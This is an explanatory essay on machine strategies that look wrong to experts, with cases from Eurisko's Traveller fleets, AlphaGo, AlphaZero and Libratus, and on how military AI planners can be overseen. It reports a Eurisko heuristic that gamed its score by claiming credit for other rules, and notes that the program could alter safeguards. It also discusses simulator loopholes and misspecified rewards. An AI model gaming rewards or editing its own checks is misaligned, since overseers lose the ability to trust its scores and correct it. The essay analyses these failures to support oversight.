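# Machine strategies that look wrong to experts: when they beat human plans, and how combat AI can be overseen

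## The question and the terms it needs

A non-intuitive strategy is a plan that competent human experts would not have considered, or would rate as poor before knowing its outcome. Computer programs have produced such strategies since at least the early 1980s, first in games and later in simulated air combat and military planning. Some of these strategies won and others were mistakes, and the two can look alike beforehand. This is now a practical problem because armed forces are bringing AI into their headquarters, where software can propose a plan that an officer must accept or refuse.

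Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, describes that officer's position. A system she has reason to respect recommends a plan with obvious risks and no benefit that she can see. If she follows her own judgment, she can defend the decision by the accepted standards of her profession, but she gives up whatever advantage the plan held. If she follows the machine, she risks lives and the campaign itself, because a wrong plan would leave her without troops where she needs them. Simpson adds that an unusual plan almost always moves danger from some of her soldiers to others, who may never learn of it. She cannot know in advance whether the plan carries more or less danger overall.

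The system's good record helps her less than one might expect. Simpson argues that such software is only as useful as its predictions of the enemy, and no exercise includes the actual enemy, who will also adapt once the fighting starts. The other reason is statistical. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the system made 100 recommendations in exercises and 92 turned out well. Ninety of the 100 resembled what her staff would have proposed, and 88 of those succeeded. The other ten looked wrong to the staff, and four of those succeeded. When a plan looks wrong, she should judge it by the four in ten rather than the 92 in 100. That lower rate is not enough reason to refuse the plan, since her own plans might have done worse in the same ten situations, and exercises rarely test the plan that the staff set aside.

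### Grant and Sherman at Vicksburg

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect advanced AI to put commanders in the position of being asked to carry out plans that seem reckless to them, and they take a precedent from the American Civil War. (Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College; Dustin Blair is an Army officer.) In the spring of 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant had stalled in front of Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi. He then planned to march deep into enemy territory and attack the city from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, who commanded one of his corps, thought this reckless. By their account, Grant left his supply depots behind, against all the military orthodoxy of the time, Sherman did his part despite his doubts, and Vicksburg fell.

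In *Memoirs of General U. S. Grant, Part 3*, Grant recalls that Sherman asked to see him alone and warned that he was walking into a trap of his own making, with a large river at his back and enemy fortifications above and below. Sherman called it an axiom of war that a large force should move from a base of supplies and guard it. He wanted to return to Memphis and come south again along the railroad. Grant's reply was mostly about politics. The last elections had gone against the war and volunteering had nearly stopped, so he argued that a retreat to Memphis would discourage the North until there were no men or supplies left to put in any base. Sherman set out his views in a letter to Grant's adjutant. Grant read it, did not answer and kept to his plan. His army of fewer than 43,000 then beat scattered forces totaling over 60,000, and it had surrounded the city twenty days after crossing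 the river. The surrender of 31,600 men there in July seemed to settle the matter. Sherman had already told visitors from Illinois that he had opposed the plan and that Grant deserved all the credit.

Grant wrote this some two decades later, and the warning is his recollection of Sherman's words. But Sherman also recorded his doubt at the time. In a letter to his brother of 26 April 1863, which Civil War Notebook (2012) reprints, he wrote that he had less confidence in this move than in "any similar undertaking of the war". So an expert did rate the plan as poor before the outcome, as the definition requires. After the surrender, Abraham Lincoln wrote to Grant that he too had feared one turn of the march was a mistake.

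The supply story has held up less well. In *Grant's Vicksburg Supply Line*, Hills goes through the orders of May 1863 and finds a working supply road from Grand Gulf, a river town that Grant took on 3 May. The depot there held over two million rations by 8 May, and some 200 loaded wagons left it for the front on 11 May. Grant meant to haul bread, coffee and salt and take the rest from the countryside. In *Cutting loose with expeditionary logistics in the Vicksburg Campaign*, Rubis and Ryan (2016) also describe escorted wagon trains, which ran for about three weeks. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet calls the tale of the abandoned supply line a myth, but notes that Grant did not maintain the line for long. The plan was risky but less bizarre than the version Hill and Blair repeat. Stories about baffling machine moves may be exaggerated in the same way, which is a reason to check what the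 program did.

The precedent also only partly fits the machine case. Sherman could question Grant, and Grant's answer showed that much of their disagreement was about the goal. Sherman was judging the army's safety, while Grant was also considering the Northern public's patience. Hill and Blair don't expect such a conversation with an advanced AI, because its explanation may be plausible but have little to do with how it arrived at the plan. They would rather have several independently built AIs check one another. Sherman also knew and trusted Grant, and as a subordinate he did not have to make the decision, whereas a commander given a machine's plan must decide whether to use it.

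One victory also does not prove that Grant's plan was better than Sherman's. Nobody tried Sherman's alternative of marching from Memphis, so there is no result to compare. Grant himself thought his army "fortunate, to say the least" to have met the enemy's forces one at a time.

### Four things that look alike in advance

A plan that looks wrong to a competent officer may be any of the following. The examples are hypothetical, and the first is Simpson's, slightly simplified.

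- A better plan: tanks enter a town where doctrine would send infantry, because the enemy has almost no infantry there and only tanks can reach the far side before he finishes fortifying it.
- A plan that exploits a flaw in the rules or the simulator: fighters circle over a target all day, because the simulator does not model fuel.
- A plan that serves the wrong goal: a brigade that earns points for avoiding losses stays in camp while the enemy takes the port it had orders to hold.
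- An error: a column heads for a bridge that the enemy destroyed last week, because the program is working from an old map.

They can look the same on paper, since each breaks with habit and the program may give each a high score. Simpson's tank example shows how small the difference can be. Armoured vehicles are vulnerable to infantry in close country such as towns and forests, and he attributes a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine to commanders who ignored this. The plan for the town is a good one if the intelligence about the enemy's infantry is right, but the same plan repeats the Russian mistake if the intelligence is wrong.

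Each fault needs a different test. Checking the map will catch the demolished bridge. A second simulator or a real aircraft would immediately expose a simulator that leaves out fuel. More practice in the same simulator never will, and a program that searches harder may only find more gaps of the same sort. A wrong goal can survive even in a perfect simulator, because the program is doing what its designers rewarded. Finding it requires reading the scoring rules and asking whether a commander would want a high score. To show that a plan really is better, it has to beat the human alternative under conditions that resemble those in which it would be used.

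In a game, there may be no difference between a better plan and an exploited flaw, because a player who wins through an odd rule has still won. But if an air force plans with a simulator that leaves out fuel consumption, a plan that relies on that omission will not work with real aircraft.

### Learning programs, advisers and weapons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without showing it the correct moves. The program acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. When a program is trained toward the wrong goal, the cause is usually the reward its designers chose.

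Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the program's opponent is itself or its earlier versions. The opponent improves as the program does, and the two can play far more games than any person could. A program trained this way can keep moves that human players had dismissed as unwise, if those moves win, but it has played only against versions of itself.

A course of action (COA) is a proposed plan for which forces do what, where and when. A staff draws up one or more, and the commander adopts, changes or rejects them. A decision-support system is software that recommends plans or targets to a person who formally decides. This definition doesn't specify how much the person really decides. Simpson argues that responsibility for the result shifts towards the institutions that approved the software.

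An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is essentially the definition in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and it covers weapons that an operator can override. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that by the early 1990s could find and destroy radar emitters and that arguably meets the definition.

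Three phrases describe a person's role in controlling a system. With a human in the loop, the system needs explicit approval before each action. A human on the loop watches the system run and can stop it or change what it does. With a human off the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running. The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons roughly match "in the loop", and its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons roughly match "on the loop", so American policy still counts a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous.

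The same machine can move between these arrangements. Simpson describes the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles. An operator can approve its fire, or let it engage targets on its own and monitor it. Just Security similarly notes that the makers and users of newer drones sometimes demand more human approval than the technology needs. The degree of human control therefore depends on how the crew uses the weapon, as well as on what the weapon can do.

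Planning software fits these categories poorly, since it fires no weapons. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall under the directive. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies within the US military. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, in the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, the term applies only to systems in which a person initiates the action, as opposed to those in which AI initiates it and people monitor. If a program writes a plan unasked and a general signs it, she is in the loop in Simpson's sense, because nothing happens without her approval, but perhaps not in the doctrine's sense.

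### What to ask of each case, and why so many are games

To learn anything from a strange machine plan, one needs to know whether it beat the human plan and by what measure, since winning more games, losing fewer aircraft in a simulator, and producing plans that staff officers judge workable are different achievements. One also needs to know whether experts could have told beforehand that the plan was good or bad, and from what evidence. A competent reviewer is a real safeguard only if experts can make that judgment. Finally, one needs to know whether human review helped or hurt. Stopping a blunder justifies the delay, but vetoing a winning plan makes the result worse, and it takes a record of both to know which happens more often.

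Much of the evidence comes from games because the first of these questions is easy to answer there. Everyone agrees who won, and the players can start again. Scharre (2023) reports in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the battle video game Dota 2, won 99.4 percent of over 7,000 games on the internet. After that many games, luck is no longer a serious explanation. Researchers can also compare the program with human players who have the same information and pieces, so that any advantage comes from how each side decides and acts.

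War has no fixed rules, and Scharre's account of the same programs suggests how much that matters. Whenever the developer of Dota 2 added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to adapt the model by hand, a process they called "surgery", to avoid training a new one from scratch. In one match the audience chose a poor set of characters for the programs, which kept using their familiar tactics and played badly. An enemy in war can make larger changes and will not announce them. Games also start with the sides roughly balanced, a situation commanders try hard to avoid.

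War also has no known scoring rule. Grant and Sherman served in the same army but disagreed about whether the mood of Northern voters should count in their planning, and no referee could settle it. Designers have to answer that question before they train a program. Nor can anyone rerun a war to test a plan. The Vicksburg campaign happened once, under one set of commanders, and a different result on one or two days in May might have made Sherman right instead of Grant.

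Military simulators and exercises imitate games by providing a score and as many repetitions as the budget allows. They can do this only because someone has specified how fuel, weather and the enemy behave. A program that trains in a simulator learns to win under those assumptions, even if some of them are wrong.

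## Eurisko's winning fleets, 1981 and 1982

Eurisko was an early program that won by taking a game's assumptions at face value. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had worked on it since 1976. On the Fourth of July weekend of 1981, he took a fleet Eurisko had designed to a Traveller tournament in San Mateo, California. Traveller was a science-fiction game with long, detailed rules for spaceship battles. Lenat had never played it or watched anyone play it before the tournament. Other players thought the fleet ridiculous, but it won all six rounds. Lenat won again in 1982, under changed rules and with a very different fleet.

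The contest was called the Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designed a fleet beforehand on a budget of one trillion credits, the game's currency, and the fleets then fought in pairs. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), published in *Artificial Intelligence*, each ship had some fifty parameters, such as armour, agility, fuel and weapons, and most could take about ten values. Fifty parameters with ten values each give 10<sup>50</sup> designs for a single ship, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, so no computer could try every design. Players had little left to decide during a battle, and the designs determined most outcomes.

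The game's designers had already modelled it with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix when costs and benefits rise in proportion, and their result was a fleet of about twenty huge ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets of about twenty fairly agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun and many energy weapons.

### How the program designed a fleet

Lenat described the game to Eurisko by hand in 146 concepts, from "game" and "weapon" to particular guns. The program stored each concept as a record with named slots. The record for the energy gun had slots for the type of weapon, its chance of hitting, and a "worth" between 0 and 1000 rating how useful such guns were on a ship. This worth started at 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Ships that relied on them kept losing, and the worth fell to 100.

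Eurisko's rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, were records of the same kind with a worth of their own. The program could therefore apply its rules to one another, revise them and write new ones. For fleet design it worked roughly like this:

1. It started from a fleet that Lenat supplied, of twenty large ships with moderate armour, and changed the number of ships, their size or their weapons. It threw out any fleet that broke the tournament's rules.
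2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between two and thirty minutes.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser and wrote several candidate rules, any of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It checked these candidates against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one candidate and broke the others, and made them fight.
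5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next changes, which at first had been random.

Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The program then kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, and tried a very different design.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a total of about 10,000 battles. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computing by the summer of 1982, which would allow about eight minutes per battle.

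The program soon settled on more and smaller ships with heavier armour. Its most general rule was to choose a design that was nearly extreme. The final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships allowed, and most of them had an agility just above the minimum. Another rule was right for the wrong reason. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, and Eurisko concluded that a weapon useless at one range is not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, although the guns had failed mainly because of armour.

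### The 1981 fleet in battle

A Traveller magazine published the winning fleet, and forum user collins355 copied out the list in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. Seventy-five of the 96 ships belonged to one slow, heavily armoured class with many small missile batteries and a cheap hull made from a hollowed-out asteroid. At 11,100 tons each, they were small only compared with their rivals. The other 21 were tankers, a few ships with big guns, and ten small craft that larger ships carried into battle.

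Lenat's figures for a typical battle, which Johnson gives as the first of the tournament, are approximate:

| | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After the first exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After the second | 70 | 11 |
| After the fourth | 46 | 1 |

A fifth exchange finished the opponent. Eurisko had lost 50 ships to destroy 19, but the first exchange had destroyed about 16 percent of its fleet and 25 percent of the opponent's. The opponent therefore had fewer ships to fire back with, while Eurisko's fire had hardly weakened, and the gap widened with each exchange. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later ones gave up after an exchange or two.

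Eurisko also had a ship for avoiding defeat. In one simulation a terrible fleet had happened to include a tiny, very agile boat, and the winning side could not finish the battle because none of its weapons could hit the boat. The program turned this accident into a rule: include one such ship. It then looked for something that could destroy it, in case an opponent had the same idea. It found a slow ship with the best possible targeting computer and one huge particle accelerator, a weapon that players usually ignored because it did nothing to heavy armour. This ship would have lost quickly to almost anything else. (Lenat wrote of a single unhittable ship, but the published list has seven, along with three of the ships designed to kill them.)

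None of these specialists mattered until the final, where the opponent also had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons. Lenat explained that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, the unhittable ship would hold the front line alone while the rest withdrew, repaired themselves and came back. The fleet could repeat this until it was winning. The opponent did a few calculations of his own and surrendered.

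### The 1982 fleet and the conflicting accounts

The organisers then banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Johnson quotes Lenat saying that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. That would have been too little time in the first year, but many of Eurisko's general rules still applied. The "nearly extreme" rule quickly led Eurisko to a ship with almost no defence. Most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. Experienced players jeered again, and the last opponent again resigned without firing. The organisers asked Lenat not to come back, and he agreed.

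The best-known account, Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), quotes Lenat as recalling that the 1981 ships had "absolutely no defense and no mobility" and sank at the first hit. The published list and Lenat's paper contradict this, since that fleet was designed around armour. Lenat seems to have mixed up the 1981 and 1982 fleets after nearly three decades. Gladwell also says Eurisko ran for ten hours a night for about a month on a hundred computers, which would be some 30,000 computer-hours, more than twenty times what Lenat reported in 1983.

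In the same interview, Lenat said that the new rules for 1982 rewarded a fleet's agility, so Eurisko's damaged ships sank themselves to bring the fleet's agility back up. This fits a fast, unarmoured fleet and may well be true, but his 1983 paper does not mention it. A 1982 fleet list could help to settle the question, but an enthusiast who reconstructed the tournaments in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) could not find one. Another enthusiast, petedavies, was unsure whether special tournament rules applied in either year. The self-sinking ships are therefore better treated as Lenat's recollection than as an established fact.

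### How much of the work was Lenat's

After each night's run, Lenat read through the results, deleted rules that he thought wrong or undesirable, and rewarded "those he understood and liked", although Gladwell writes that he gave the program no advice. Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40, and thought that neither could have won alone. He credited the program with all the unusual designs and with recognising the value of most of them. He had recognised the value of the rest himself, and had caught errors that Eurisko would have taken a very long time to correct.

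No one tested that claim. Lenat did not enter a fleet that Eurisko had designed unsupervised, and he might have found the same fleet with a much simpler program that only simulated battles. Researchers may eventually be able to check the claim. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer known as White_Flame describes finding the lost code in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death, along with files related to Traveller. Another enthusiast has since got Eurisko running. According to a Traveller forum thread, *eurisko lives*, the people restoring it promised to release the Traveller material later.

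Eurisko also worked on improving its own heuristics, and one case from that work shows the value of Lenat's supervision most clearly. One of the first heuristics it wrote quickly rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why the rule was so good. After watching it closely, he found that it did nothing useful. Whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so collected credit for the work of other rules.

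This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest could not modify it. Lenat found the fault by asking how the rule had earned its score. The score alone would not have revealed the problem, because it was one of the highest in the system.

### Better strategy, or better use of a rulebook?

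Lenat thought that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes and that little of what it found would apply to real naval design. Some of its tricks were certainly loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most of its ships also carried a single laser that was useless as a weapon but could absorb enemy fire under the rules for allocating damage.

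The core of the 1981 fleet is harder to dismiss because it followed ordinary good strategy, which is to spend money so that the enemy's spending is wasted. The rival ships carried many energy weapons, and Eurisko's armour made them useless. In most of the tournament battles, the 75 armoured ships and their missiles were enough without the specialists. The runner-up had designed a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one person had found much of the answer without Eurisko.

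Within the game, Eurisko's fleet was better than the usual human one. Eurisko won two tournaments of six rounds each, and although many opponents resigned early, they had good reason to fight on if they saw a chance. These wins are weaker evidence that Eurisko was the best player in the country. Hobby Pages notes that conventional fleets won two other Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments in 1981, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, and that there was no play-off, although the blog's author expects Eurisko would have won one.

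The fleet was non-intuitive: players laughed at it, and the designers' own model led to a different kind of fleet. Yet two opponents worked out, before anyone had fired, that they would lose. A sceptical expert with the rulebook, both fleet lists and some patience could have done the same before the tournament, without knowing anything about how Eurisko worked, because the rulebook fully described the world in which the fleets fought.

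The tournament fully restored the winner's fleet after each round, so Eurisko could lose half its ships in every battle and still start the next at full strength. In a campaign without that rule, the 46 ships that survived the first battle might have had to face a fresh fleet of twenty. If each ship did as much damage as in the first battle's opening exchange, Eurisko's side would have been wiped out after destroying about five. Such losses might still be acceptable to a country that could replace them, since Eurisko had lost about half of one trillion-credit fleet while destroying all of another. But each of the main ships had a crew of 131, so fifty of them carried more than 6,500 people, and the scoring did not count crew deaths.

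Supply and movement hardly mattered either. collins355's thread lists the entry requirements, which included the ability to travel between stars and to refuel from a gas giant. Players had to show on paper that their fleets met these requirements, but the battles did not test them. Many of Eurisko's ships were designed to use drop tanks, fuel tanks that a ship can throw away to gain speed. Lenat noted that this could leave a ship stranded after the battle. That hardly matters in a tournament, where the fleet is about to be restored, but in a campaign the enemy could leave the stranded ships behind and attack somewhere else.

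No one asked Eurisko to design a fleet for a campaign, so we can't judge from its victories how well it would have done. If the rules had covered supply, repair and lost crews, it would probably have designed a different fleet. It might also have found new gaps in those rules. Programs that search modern combat simulators for battle plans can still find gaps in the simulators' rules.

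## AlphaGo's move 37 and how self-play finds unfamiliar moves

Go has far fewer loopholes for a program to exploit than Traveller did. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player who surrounds enemy stones captures them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. People have played the game for thousands of years, and professionals had firm opinions about which moves were bad. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company Google DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game (counting both players' moves) has become the standard example of a machine's move that looked wrong to experts.

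### Move 37

On 10 March AlphaGo, playing black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the other stone towards the edge. Players usually object that playing it so high gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

Simpson quotes the first reactions to move 37 from a documentary about the match. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, who was a judge at the match and had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, said that humans never play the move because it is bad, and added "we don't know why; it's just bad". He later said that the stone had made all the earlier ones work together. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that it was creative.

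AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a person choosing among them at random would have played it about thirty times as often. The estimate measures only how unusual the move was, and many terrible moves would have scored just as low.

The move was also part of a longer plan. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, notes that AlphaGo had already broken with custom by leaving the bottom of the board early at move 13 and making a small threat at move 15 that professionals usually save for later. Moves 29 and 37 made those stones useful, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory there.

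Move 37 is famous, but it may not have won the game. Simpson calls it decisive but reports that some observers thought the game was balanced for a long time afterwards. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a running account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, reports that the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in the endgame, when he was short of time. One victory cannot show whether the move was decisive, just as it could not settle the matter at Vicksburg. In Go, however, strong programs could test this by playing thousands of games from the position before move 37, half with AlphaGo's move and half with a conventional one.

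### The two networks

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used one neural network to decide which moves deserved attention and another to judge positions without playing them out to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account, describing the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* list the program that played in Seoul as a later version, so some settings may have changed.

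The policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's move in 29.4 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted correctly 57 percent of the time on positions it had not seen. (Simpson's figure of 30 million human games actually counts positions.) The one-in-10,000 figure for move 37 is an estimate of how likely a human was to play it.

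DeepMind then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play. In one day the copy played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, earning +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

The value network estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on every position from the human games, but it memorised the outcomes and did badly on new positions. The researchers then generated over 30 million more games between programs and trained the network to predict the result from a single position in each. At some point in each game, the program made a random legal move. The researchers took the position right after that move, and the improved copy played the rest of the game against itself. The value network therefore learned from millions of positions that a sensible player would never have reached, which also helps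 to explain moves like 37.

Its output runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, with 0 for an even game.

### The tree search

During a game, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations before each move. Each simulation went through the same steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move for each side in turn, until the search reaches a position it has not examined before.
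2. Use the policy network to give every legal move there a probability.
3. Judge the position twice, once with the value network and once by playing the game to its end with a cruder network that picks moves in two millionths of a second. Average the two results.
4. Pass this average back up and update the record of every move that led there.

When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move that it had visited most often. The "most promising" move in step 1 is the one with the highest value of

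Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where

- Q is the average result of all the simulations that have gone through the move so far, between −1 and +1;
- P is the move's prior, meaning the probability that the policy network gave it;
- N is the number of visits to all the moves in that position together;
- n is the number of visits to this move;
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. DeepMind used 5.

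The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that people tend to play and that the search has not yet tried much. The bonus shrinks as n grows, so after many visits the search keeps choosing a move only if it has led to good results. Meanwhile, √N slowly raises the bonus of every move that the search rarely tries.

Suppose that two moves have the same Q, and that their priors are 0.4 and 0.0001. The search begins with the common move and keeps returning to it. Since Q is the same for both, only the bonuses matter, and c and √N appear in both of them and cancel out. The search turns to the rare move when 0.4/(1 + n) has fallen to 0.0001, which happens after about 4,000 visits to the common one. With c at 5, and leaving out all other moves, the bonuses are as follows:

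| Visits to the common move | Its bonus | Bonus of the untried rare move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 4,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

A different c would multiply both bonuses by the same amount, and the rare move would still wait for about 4,000 visits.

After its first visit, the rare move's bonus halves to 0.016. If its result is better than the common move's average by more than that, which is less than one percentage point of winning chance on this scale, the search goes straight back to it. The rare move is still some 4,000 visits behind, but AlphaGo searched for longer whenever the most visited move did not have the best average, which gave moves discovered late time to catch up. If the usual moves turn out badly, their Q drops and the search reaches the unusual ones sooner.

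The priors in this search came from the network trained to imitate people, although the self-play copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better this way, presumably because people consider a wide range of good moves while the copy concentrated on one. AlphaGo therefore started with the moves a person would consider. Self-play affected the search through the value network, which was never given a rule that a shoulder hit on the fifth line is bad. An interview published by the University of Toronto contains the same explanation, that human-like preferences guide the search at first but better results elsewhere can outweigh them.

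### Winning by half a point

Training rewarded AlphaGo equally for a win by half a point and a win by fifty. As a result, Simpson writes, the program chooses a 90 percent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 percent chance of a large one. People usually prefer a large lead, partly because they enjoy it and partly because it is normally a good sign that they will win.

To see how this produces moves that look weak, suppose AlphaGo is ten points ahead and one corner is still unsettled. It can attack there and probably gain five points, or make the corner safe and lose two. The safe move gives it a better chance of winning because it leaves Lee fewer ways to turn the game around. A commentator counting territory will see a seven-point mistake, made up of the two points AlphaGo gave up and the five it could have gained.

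In the first game in Seoul, a professional described AlphaGo's move 80 as "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether the program had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the last risks in that area. Commentators on the second game also noticed moves that gave up points for no visible reason, and Irpan (2016) explained them in the same way. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. According to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo did not aim for large margins. Okun, who reported from the event, likewise wrote that the program had let Ke get that close.

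This explanation can excuse almost any weak move, because a program that is ahead can also give up points by mistake and still win. Kierulf wanted to see AlphaGo's evaluation of move 80, which would help show whether the move was a mistake, provided the evaluation was right.

Go players lose little by ignoring the margin of victory. In war, that margin includes the number of dead and the forces left for the next battle, so a commander might well choose the 89 percent option.

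### Game four

Lee had already lost the match before the fourth game on 13 March. AlphaGo was ahead for the first half. Lee, playing white, then made move 78, in the middle of the board. Google DeepMind puts the chance of that move at one in 10,000 as well. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to the American radio station WFAE (2016), Hassabis posted that the program "thought" it was doing well until move 87, by which he meant only that the output of its value network was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". By then AlphaGo had played four moves based on a false estimate. It resigned after move 180.

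The selection rule may explain why AlphaGo's calculations missed Lee's move. The search applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, so it may not try a reply with a prior of 0.0001 until it has visited that position thousands of times. Most positions several moves ahead never get that many visits. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the 70 percent estimate came after Lee had played the move, when AlphaGo no longer had to predict it. The value network or the search from that position must have misjudged the position.

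AlphaGo's play then collapsed. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future chances. Ignoring the margin hurt AlphaGo here. When every sound move probably loses, a program that counts only wins gains nothing by losing narrowly, so it may play a bad threat on the small chance that the opponent will answer wrongly. A human professional would more likely have kept the score close and waited for Lee to make a mistake.

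Lee's move 78 may not have been sound either. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the later program KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead in the same position. If so, the move worked because AlphaGo was not strong enough to answer it.

Michael Redmond, an American professional, thought that AlphaGo's move 48 in the fifth game looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four. Hassabis, who headed the company that built AlphaGo, said it might instead have been a new idea that worked. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but the game was close until the end, so the result did not show whether the move was a mistake or a good idea.

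Nobody in Seoul could overrule AlphaGo. As Simpson points out, the person who placed its stones on the board had no other role. If Fan Hui had held a veto and acted on his first reaction, he would have blocked move 37. At move 79 a veto could have helped, since the commentators saw that Lee's reply was strong. But a reviewer who relied on AlphaGo's own estimate would have seen a 70 percent chance of winning and allowed the mistake.

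### AlphaZero's sacrifices

DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, using reinforcement learning alone, as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes. According to Simpson, it played itself 4.9 million times and then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. DeepMind applied the same approach to chess with AlphaZero.

Chess players learn early that a pawn is worth one point, a rook five and a queen nine, and that they should not give up points without getting something back. No one gave AlphaZero these values. It learned to keep its pieces only when that helped it win. Scharre reports that it sacrifices pieces early, sometimes for no immediate gain, to open lines of attack against the king. It also favours moves that leave it more options later. Simpson adds that it will give up a queen for a better position.

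These sacrifices are a fairly pure example of new strategy. Chess players have minutes to think about a move and need no physical skill to make it, so the advantage doesn't come from fast reflexes. AlphaZero examined some 60,000 positions a second, and knowing which sacrifices work and how to follow them up may require that kind of calculation. Scharre notes that people find its way of combining attacks hard to reproduce. But grandmasters have adopted some of its ideas, which they could not have done if its advantage had been only speed.

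### Bet sizes in poker

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, but in poker each player holds some cards that opponents can't see. A player's bets give away information about those cards, and an opponent who spots a pattern can exploit it. A good player therefore has to vary their play, sometimes betting heavily on a weak hand.

Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals, made bets that were unusually small or unusually large, up to twenty times the amount already in the pot. Human experts rarely do this, because it seems reckless to risk $2,000 for a pot of $100. Huge bets can work because they let a player bluff much more often. Suppose it is the last bet of the hand, and the opponent's cards can beat only a bluff. If Libratus bets $100, the opponent pays $100 for the chance to win $200, and should call if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If it bets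 $2,000, the opponent pays $2,000 for the chance to win $2,100, and should call only if nearly half are bluffs. If Libratus makes the huge bet with the right mixture of excellent and worthless hands, the opponent cannot gain by always calling or always folding.

The player has to bluff at close to the right rate. If he bluffs too often, the opponent can call every time and win large sums. If he bluffs too rarely, the opponent can fold every time, and the strong hands earn only the $100 in the pot. In poker theory, a strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Libratus was hard to beat because it kept this amount low across many bet sizes at once. Daniel McAulay, a professional who lost to it, said that it split its bets into three, four or five sizes and that "no human has the ability to do that". Simpson, drawing on Scharre's book, similarly says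 that Libratus could use plays that experts generally consider poor because it estimated the probabilities more precisely.

People can understand and copy the very large bet, but much of its value depends on a precision they lack. Reaction time played no part. The professionals occasionally found situations that Libratus had not worked out in advance, and it played badly in them. Its researchers had it calculate those parts of the game overnight. An army might not have that much time to fix a gap in its planning software.

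### StarCraft and Dota

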